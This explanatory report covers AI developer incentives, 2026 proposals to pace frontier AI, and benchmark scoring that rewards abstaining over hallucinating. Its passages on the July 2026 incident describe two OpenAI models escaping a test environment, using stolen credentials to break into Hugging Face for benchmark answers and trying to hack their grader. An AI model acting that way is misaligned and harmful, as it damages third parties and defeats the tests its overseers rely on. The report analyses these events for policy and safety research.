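# Changing what AI developers are rewarded for: safety and truthfulness metrics, and partial pacing of frontier AI

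## What are AI developers rewarded for, and what do the two proposals change?

A small number of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. These companies, called frontier developers or frontier labs, include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI. They face pressure from customers, investors and each other when deciding how fast to build and how carefully to test. Two kinds of proposal aim to change that pressure. One changes how a model's or company's success is scored, so that truthful or safe behaviour raises the score. The other slows some parts of AI development, by rule or by agreement, without restricting the rest.

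Most writers use "frontier" loosely, but California's SB 53, a state law on catastrophic risks from AI, defines it by computing power. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the law counts a model as frontier if training it, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model, and a "large" one also has revenue above $500 million a year.

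### Scores, rewards and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning is a common way of training a model. The model produces many outputs, a grader gives each one a numerical score, called the training reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The grader may be a person, a simple program or another AI model. Developers also run their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, such as three hundred mathematics problems with a point for each correct solution. Developers include benchmark results in launch announcements, and buyers and journalists use them to compare models.

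People mostly use these numbers as proxy measures, which stand in for something harder to measure. For example, a hospital that buys a model wants sound advice about its own patients. It can't measure that in advance, so it looks at the model's scores on medical exam questions. A proxy works tolerably well as long as nobody is trying hard to raise it. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure gets worse once it becomes a target. Both people and AI models find ways to raise the number without improving what it is meant to measure.

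An incident from July 2026 makes a good example. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the open internet and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were after the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them. With the answers in hand, a model can score highly on the benchmark whether or not it can solve a single one of the problems. (The break-in was, awkwardly, rather good evidence of hacking ability, but that isn't what the score would have recorded.)

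Companies are judged on their revenue, investment, the researchers they hire, and whether they reach new capabilities first. Here, an optimised metric is any score by which others judge a model, team or company, and which its choices therefore push up. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years. The frontier labs have to earn a profit on that spending. According to Mills, this means outpacing competitors and keeping customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often more cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic also needed to keep producing better models to justify the multi-trillion-dollar valuations at which they hoped to go public. A lead helps with hiring too, since many researchers want to work on the strongest models.

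Being first matters more than it used to because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so a company whose models are ahead can use them to get further ahead. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's October share-sale filing to mean that closing this loop is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

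Safety counts for much less in most of these scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and a company has less reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. But a developer that holds back a release for more testing immediately risks losing market share to a less careful one. Companies still have some incentive to make safe products. Customers dislike products that misbehave, and Mills notes that President Trump, among others, points to civil and criminal liability as a further reason. However, any lawsuit would come after the harm, while a rival may release a new model as soon as next week.

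### Why no company slows down alone

AI companies might race even if the people running them would all rather go more slowly. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The table below shows the dilemma for two companies, A and B. The points are invented and stand for everything a company cares about, including not causing a disaster.

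| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B goes slowly, A gets 3 for going slowly too and 4 for going fast, because it pulls ahead. If B goes fast, A gets 1 for going slowly and 2 for going fast. So whatever B does, A gains a point by going fast. B faces the same numbers, so both go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by going slowly. A promise to go slowly doesn't help much by itself, since each company does better by breaking it.

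The dilemma depends on how the outcomes are ranked, and people disagree about the ranking. Someone who thinks the danger is small may prefer two fast companies to two slow ones, which makes the situation ordinary competition. That seems close to the view of Trump, who wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" in a post that Mills quotes. The real contest also has more than two players, some of whom are ahead, and they move repeatedly, so each can respond to what the others did. Economists have built formal models with some of these features, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits one from 2016 with showing that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

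### Where each proposal acts

"Flipped metric" and "partial pacing regime" are descriptive labels for the two proposals, not established terms. A flipped metric is an optimised metric changed so that truthful or safe behaviour, which used to lower the score or not count, now raises it. A partial pacing regime is a set of rules or commitments that slows some activities, developers or countries but not others.

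A flipped metric changes the numbers in the table. If customers, investors or regulators take two points off any company that goes fast at the expense of safety, going fast alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and going fast together is worth 0 instead of 2. A then does better by going slowly, whether B goes slowly (3 against 2) or fast (1 against 0). With these payoffs, any deduction of more than one point would be enough. Nobody has to forbid going fast, and the companies can still compete as hard as they like, because going slowly now gives each of them a better result.

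Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the Department of Homeland Security, spoke of a similar "reframing of what we consider successful" in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He drew a comparison with airlines, which count as successful when they run on time and haven't crashed in years. The same change can apply to a single test. If a benchmark gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model loses nothing by guessing, and a developer who wants a high score has no reason to train it to stop. If the benchmark deducts points for wrong answers, a model that admits it doesn't know can score higher than one that guesses.

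The weak point is measurement, because someone has to assess safety or truthfulness well enough to deduct points from the right company. The new measure is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it as much as to the old one.

Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast frontier AI capabilities advance. It limits the choices in the table without changing the numbers. If a rule really does stop both companies from going fast, only the top left box remains, and each gets 3. The rule can achieve this even if both still want to win as badly as before, but each company then still has reason to cheat and to suspect the other of cheating. A partial regime removes only some of the fast options. For instance, it might cap the computing power used to build better AI while leaving companies free to sell the models they already have.

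The proposals also differ in who can start them. One test designer or large customer can change a metric immediately, though perhaps with little effect, while a pacing rule does little unless it covers most of the companies near the frontier.

### Pacing and pausing

Pacing is a milder demand than a pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a halt of at least six months to the training of the most powerful models. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further, pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that pacing means companies take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. He wrote that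 it does not mean halting training or technical progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, similarly said that progress will stay rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work has real costs (ABC News, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

Amodei's case for slowing down now also explains why he saw little point in the 2023 proposal. He said the question then was what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about how a dangerous system might fail. Current models can do these things, and he thinks even one or two extra years of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Whether he is right depends on how the companies would use the time, which limiting the pace of development doesn't determine.

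"Slower than otherwise" is a loose standard because nobody can observe how fast a company would have gone, so almost any delay can count as pacing. Berkowitz said it remained to be seen whether the companies would even agree on what "slow" meant.

### How pacing came to the fore in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to openly ask for a way to pause AI development worldwide, according to Axios. It also disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. On July 28, employees of several frontier companies published a short joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

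The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They described each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, the same situation shown in the table above. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would require, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but wanted the option of slowing down later.

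The statement had 1,171 names soon after it appeared, and 1,324 by August 2, when Willison (2026) wrote about it. Amodei signed, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines (a smaller AI company) and Google's vice president for AI safety and alignment. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* cites an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind lab, or about 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff. The staff totals come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. Mowshowitz found SpaceX's AI division conspicuously missing. The signatures are better evidence of support among these companies' leaders and researchers than among their workforces, since most employees did not sign and could have had many reasons not to.

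Some people who worry about AI thought the statement was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, called it "softpedaling". He objected that talking about realising AI's potential presents a mortal danger as a good thing that needs some care. Mowshowitz partly agreed but thought that fewer people would have signed a blunter statement, which is probably true.

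Amodei's essay followed on September 12 and, unlike the July statement, called for slowing down now. He gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that was scoring them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

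His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
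3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The endorsements came within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and the details needed working through. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, objected to a coordinated slowdown, though Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement.

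Other critics questioned the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a race for market share and investor cash is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning that race, and doubted that the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the whole effort was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate.

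Sacks was in effect asking them to move to the worst box in the table, where a company goes slowly while its rival goes fast. Anthropic's October filing suggests that it saw the choice the same way. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company would accept evaluators on its own but would do the rest only if the whole industry did.

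## Can benchmarks be scored so that admitting ignorance beats guessing?

The most developed proposal for a flipped metric concerns the mark a language model gets for replying "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that models keep inventing facts partly because the tests that matter most to developers reward them for it. Nature published the paper in April 2026. Three of its four authors did the work at OpenAI and the fourth at Georgia Tech.

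Researchers call a confident, plausible falsehood a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that came before the Nature article. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, all wrong because he was born in autumn. The model could have abstained (declined to answer), for instance by saying that it didn't know. Kalai and colleagues compare it to a student who would rather bluff in an exam than leave a blank.

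### Why guessing wins

When a correct answer scores one point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some answer always has at least a small chance of being right.

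Kalai and colleagues found a real case of guessing improving a model's score when they ran two of OpenAI's smaller models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost everything and got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. A buyer comparing accuracy would choose o4-mini, which gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers reran both models with an instruction to always make a best guess, GPT-5-mini came out ahead, 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

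Developers look at scores like these when they choose training data, training methods and which version to release, so model behavior that raises accuracy tends to persist even if nobody at the company wants it.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten benchmarks they examined gave essentially no credit for abstaining. The benchmarks came from four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in June 2025: Stanford's HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench (programming problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields).

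The exception was WildBench, in which an AI grader marks replies to real user chats out of ten. Even there, guessing probably scores higher than admitting ignorance. The marking guide gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, which would include most replies of "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the four leaderboards stopped updating in 2025. But the leaderboards were chosen because they were popular and influential, which makes sense for studying what developers try to score well on. The paper also notes that Google and OpenAI have published their own models' results on several of these tests. Some less prominent tests reward abstaining. One test of social bias describes a bombing and two people of different religions running away, then asks who planted the bomb, and the correct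 answer is that nobody can tell from the description.

The authors think adding more such tests probably wouldn't be enough, because one good hallucination test can't outweigh many accuracy tests that reward guessing. They also doubt that calibration error, which Humanity's Last Exam reports alongside accuracy, would solve the problem. Calibration error compares how confident a model says it is with how often it is right. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score while still giving its users false answers.

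### Errors that begin in pretraining

Scoring is one cause of hallucination. Another is pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that this stage produces errors even if every statement in the text is true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Any language model can do the sorting: treat a statement as valid if the model gives it more than some fixed probability. A model that sorts badly must be giving too much probability to false statements, so it will sometimes write them. For a test made up half of valid statements and half of errors, the result is:

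error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting mistakes) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small. For people whom the training text never mentions, nothing distinguishes the true birthday from other dates, so sorting goes wrong about half the time. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny. The error rate then comes out near 100% if the model has learned always to state a date.

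The paper estimates how many questions are like this using an idea of Alan Turing's. If you draw items at random, the share you have seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new to you. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a freshly pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training text repeats them constantly. The paper cites later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support this relationship.

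Rare facts don't explain every error. Models miscount the letters in a word because they process text in chunks longer than a letter. They also invent book and article references, even though real references tend to appear in many places.

All this applies to models straight out of pretraining, and later training can teach them to abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that hallucinations aren't inevitable because models can abstain, but that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions can't be answered, whatever the model's size or search tools. Whether developers train their models to abstain depends partly on how they score abstention.

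### The penalty and the threshold

Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer, where L is the penalty. A model whose answer has probability p of being right expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering. That is more than zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

We call the right-hand side t. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only if its confidence is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3, only if its confidence is above 75%.

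A benchmark can create the same incentive without negative marks. If it gives one point for a right answer, none for a wrong answer and t for abstaining, answering earns p on average, so the model should again answer only when p is greater than t. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns this scale into the penalty scale, so both scales rank models identically. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) gives the threshold for any scoring scheme as (abstain − wrong)/(right − wrong), where each term is the score for that outcome.

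In an invented example with 100 questions, Model A answers all of them and gets 30 right and 70 wrong. Model B gets 28 right and 12 wrong and abstains on the other 60.

| Penalty L | Answer only if more than t sure | Model A | Model B | Blank paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 30 | 28 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −40 | +16 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −180 | −8 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −600 | −80 | 0 |

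Model A's accuracy is two points higher than model B's, but A gives 58 more wrong answers to get two more right. Any penalty above 2/58 of a point, or about 0.03, per wrong answer therefore puts B ahead. A model scores above a blank paper only when it is right on more than a fraction t of the questions it attempts. At a penalty of 3 points, t is 75%, so B scores below a blank paper because it is right on only 28 of the 40 questions it attempts, or 70%.

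This arithmetic is old. School exams have long taken off marks for wrong answers, and the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases in 1970. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. They want the most popular benchmarks to change their marking, instead of leaving the problem to specialist tests, and they want each question to state how it will be marked, which they call an open rubric. A closed rubric leaves out the penalty for a wrong answer. A model with 60% confidence in its answer should give it if the penalty is 1 and abstain if the penalty is 3, so it needs that information to choose correctly. An open rubric can also state that there is no penalty, so that a model that usually abstains when uncertain can guess as freely as any other.

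### What the case study rewarded

In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four frontier models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know which kind of scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a consistency check, a simple method for reducing hallucination. With this check, the model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it says "I don't know".

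The table shows the average score per question without the check and then with it.

| | Closed, L = 0 | Closed, L = 1 | Open, L = 0 | Open, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

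The check cut errors for every model. Under ordinary accuracy marking (the first column), it also lowered every model's score, because some of the answers it threw away were right. A developer who cared about that score would leave the check out. With an open rubric, the check raised scores at every penalty tested.

The second column complicates this a little. A penalty of 1 rewarded the check even when the models weren't told about the penalty, so most of the change in incentive comes from the penalty itself. Stating the rule did raise the unmodified models' scores at L = 1 (Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22), and it meant that a cautious method no longer reduced plain accuracy. But where the rubric told models never to abstain, the check was replaced with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers, so the gains of one or two points in the third column come from a different method. Still,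 switching methods to suit the stated marking is more or less what an open rubric is meant to encourage.

Kalai and colleagues also tried thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9. They report that the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. But the models were still badly overconfident and didn't abstain enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at both penalties, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have beaten them.

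### Whether models follow the rule

If a model abstains more after reading a rule, it may be following the rule, or it may just be reacting to the mention of abstaining. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate these explanations using 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On 500 factual questions with a threshold of 75%, the models abstained 20% of the time. When Moon added one line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

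To test whether these models just couldn't judge how likely they were to be right, Moon told them the probability that a candidate answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. They only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly. Some larger models did better. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but raising the threshold increased its abstention on its own answers by only 3.4 points. The frontier models in the Nature study did respond to the threshold, so the problem may shrink as models improve, but Moon tested no models larger than 32 billion parameters.

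The wording of the incentive matters too. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told GPT-5 mini that it would get 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. By the formula above, it should have answered only when more than 70% sure, but about 42% of the answers it gave were wrong. That share hardly changed when they multiplied the penalty by 100, which raises the threshold to over 99%. It fell to about 29% when they instead multiplied the reward for abstaining by 100.

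In theory, penalizing wrong answers and rewarding abstention are interchangeable, and a small check by Kalai and colleagues suggested that their models did about equally well with either. But GPT-5 mini clearly responded differently to the two. A benchmark designer who wants models to respond to the stakes should probably give credit for abstaining instead of penalizing wrong answers. The amount of credit may matter less, since Moon's models barely responded when it increased.

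### Does it carry over to ordinary questions?

People who ask a chatbot about a visa or a medicine don't tell it how its answer will be scored. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes closed rubrics, which hide the scoring rules from the model, closer to real use. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt states a penalty for wrong answers and keep guessing when it doesn't.

The limited evidence on training isn't encouraging. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to answer or abstain correctly at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at thresholds not used in training. It answered 17% of questions at a threshold of 30% and 31% at 50%, when it should have answered fewer at the higher threshold. At 75% it answered 1%. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, it answered over 93%. A version trained on four thresholds did answer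 less as the threshold rose, but the same line removed its caution too.

When the question stated no rule, the trained model abstained slightly less than before. This shows that a model can limit its caution to questions that state a scoring rule, but it isn't a fair test of whether caution spreads by itself, because Moon's training had taught the model to answer questions without one. The results also come from one small model. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, whose score rose from below that of a blank paper to above it at a threshold it hadn't seen. Moon cites mixed results elsewhere. One group found that reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt left a model's decisions insensitive to the threshold, while another had more success training a separate model for each penalty.

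The proposal could still help without any carry-over. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of SimpleQA questions with no rubric at all and on 1.5% when told to guess. So OpenAI had already built a model that was cautious by default and would guess on request, and ordinary accuracy marking made it look worse than o4-mini. An open rubric removes that disadvantage. It doesn't positively reward caution in everyday use, however, since a model that bluffs whenever it sees no rubric would do just as well. To catch that, a benchmark would have to apply a penalty without announcing it. (Whether models behave differently because they are trying to please a grader is a wider problem, which comes up later.)

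Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, ran a test of this kind on three commercial products that answer questions by searching a customer's documents. They asked each of 1,000 questions three times and deducted 4 points for a wrong answer, without telling the products about the penalty. The documents lacked the answers to 18 of the questions, so the products should have declined to answer them. Google's product answered them 98% of the time, OpenAI's 22% and CustomGPT.ai's 17%. All three were right 97% to 98% of the time on the questions they answered, so measuring only that accuracy would have hidden almost all of the difference.

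### Who sets the penalty?

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how the answer will be used. Making up what an acronym stands for does little harm, as Kalai and colleagues point out, but a made-up weight limit for a lift could kill someone. Any single penalty will suit some users badly, and the choice can determine which model ranks first.

Ravikumar re-marked published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024 and found that their ranking depended on the penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, OpenAI's o1-preview came first and Claude 3 Sonnet fourth. With a penalty of 2, Claude 3 Sonnet came first and o1-preview fifth. Claude 3 Sonnet answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly, against 42.7% for o1-preview, but it declined to answer three quarters of them. A company with a cautious model would therefore have good reason to lobby for a high penalty. At both penalties,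 all eight models scored worse than a blank paper would have.

Ravikumar proposes publishing scores across the whole range of thresholds, so readers can pick the one that matches how much harm a wrong answer would do them. A hospital could look at the scores for a 95% threshold, and a novelist at those for zero. Kalai and colleagues also want tests at several penalties, mainly to see whether a model adjusts to them. Publishing several scores seems better than arguing over one threshold, but leaderboards exist because people like a single ranking, so someone will still choose which threshold to rank models by.

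Higher penalties also increase the effect of mistakes in the answer key. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used general knowledge test. A model whose right answer is marked wrong loses 1 point under plain accuracy, but 10 points if wrong answers carry a 9-point penalty.

### Too much abstention

A model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, but then it is useless. Zong and colleagues found that telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain can make them answer far fewer questions. On questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini went from answering 97% to answering 29%. Its error rate on the answers it gave fell from 53% to 22%, but it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, answered only 0.2% of the questions.

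The researchers measured the lost answers by going back to each abstention and making the model guess. If the guess was wrong, abstaining had avoided an error, and if it was right, abstaining had lost a correct answer. Any benchmark that rewards abstaining could use the same method. They also found that the problem has partial remedies. When they had GPT-5 mini state its confidence and gave it the scoring rule and a short list of principles about honesty, it answered 56% of the questions, keeping 81% of its right answers and withholding 64% of its wrong ones.

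Training can also make models abstain too often. Moon cites work in which models trained by reinforcement learning with an option to abstain ended up always abstaining. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that a third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product were abstentions on questions whose answers it had already retrieved.

The scoring rule discourages unnecessary abstention, since a model that abstains when it is 95% sure gives up points at every threshold below 95%. But an average score can hide who is worse off. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that abstains on medical questions in Swahili because it was trained on less Swahili. Abstaining is better than guessing there, but Swahili speakers still get fewer answers, and the overall score would still look fine. Ravikumar therefore wants benchmarks to report abstention separately by language and group, for questions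 of equal difficulty. That would show whether a model abstains more for some groups because its answers to them would be less accurate, or does so even when they would be equally accurate.

### Who has adopted it

A few developers and benchmark makers have started using such scores. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score", which adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong one. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. Ravikumar points to AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it in 2025. Another public leaderboard, FACTS, reports both models' accuracy and how often they hedge.

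These are additions to the usual tests, and Kalai and colleagues thought such additions would not be enough. Ravikumar wrote in September 2026 that the dominant benchmarks still gave no credit for declining to answer. But the four that Ravikumar examined in detail all date from 2021 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about the tests developers now care about most.

Penalizing errors changes the rankings. With 1 point deducted per error, GPT-4o fell from second on accuracy to sixth among the eight 2024 models, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. In the test of document-search products, Google's came first on accuracy, with 96.8% to OpenAI's 94.8%. With 4 points deducted per error, and any answer to a question the documents couldn't support counted as an error, OpenAI's moved ahead, 0.86 to 0.79, though the gap narrowly missed statistical significance.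 CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, but its own product came last on both measures, so they are unlikely to have chosen the penalty to favor it.

New scores on a changed benchmark would not be comparable with old ones, so Ravikumar suggests publishing both for a while. A fair objection is that developers may not need the change. Ravikumar accepts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have measurably improved how their models abstain through honesty training, even though the main benchmarks kept rewarding guesses. Developers evidently respond to more than leaderboards. However, a 2025 study that Ravikumar cites found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, though it compared only two pairs of models.

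## Can developers be made to compete on safety?

Abstention is fairly easy to score, because a benchmark's designer has an answer key and only has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers. Most of what people mean by safety has no answer key, including whether a model lies under pressure, helps someone make a weapon or breaks into computers it wasn't asked to access. Safety also includes how thoroughly a company tests its models and whether it would hold back a dangerous one.

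For a safety score to change what developers do, it has to measure something other than general capability, because a score that mostly tracks capability gives companies another reason to do what they were already doing. It has to mean the same thing at different companies, so that people can compare them. And customers, recruits, investors or regulators have to act on it.

### Is it safety or just capability?

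Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether the safety benchmarks of the time measured anything separate from capability. They use the title word to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety. If a benchmark score rises whenever a developer trains a bigger model, the developer can train one and announce that it is safer.

They started with the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They reduced these results to one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark arranged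 so that a higher score meant safer. A correlation of 1 means that both put the models in the same order, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one order is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
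| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting tricks for getting harmful help | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
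| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. So TruthfulQA scores correlated with capability about as strongly as scores on the two maths sections correlate with each other. Around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem.

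A high correlation suggests that a property will improve as models do, so there is less need to reward it separately, even if it is important. A low correlation isn't enough to show that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would also produce one. The case for a new incentive is probably strongest at the bottom of the table, where more capable models did worse.

The test also can't show why two scores rise together. *LPS-Bench* (2026) measures how safely AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) plan long computer tasks. More capable agents tended to be safer, especially those from companies that keep their models closed. The paper attributes this partly to better reasoning and partly to safety training. If the companies with the strongest models also do the most safety training, even a benchmark that measures the training accurately will correlate with capability. In *PropensityBench*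 (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous actions, the correlation with capability was only about 0.10.

### Do safety benchmarks agree with each other?

Companies are harder to compare on safety if two tests of the same thing produce different winners. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Reasoning benchmarks mostly agreed on which models were better. Benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for spotting unsafe content often didn't, and their correlations were frequently near or below zero. Two rival companies could therefore each choose a bias test on which they beat the other. The researchers caution that this doesn't necessarily mean the tests are badly made, because a word like "bias" may cover several different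 things.

They also found that a test's format predicted its agreement with other tests better than its subject did. Tests in which an AI grader marks free-form replies tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure.

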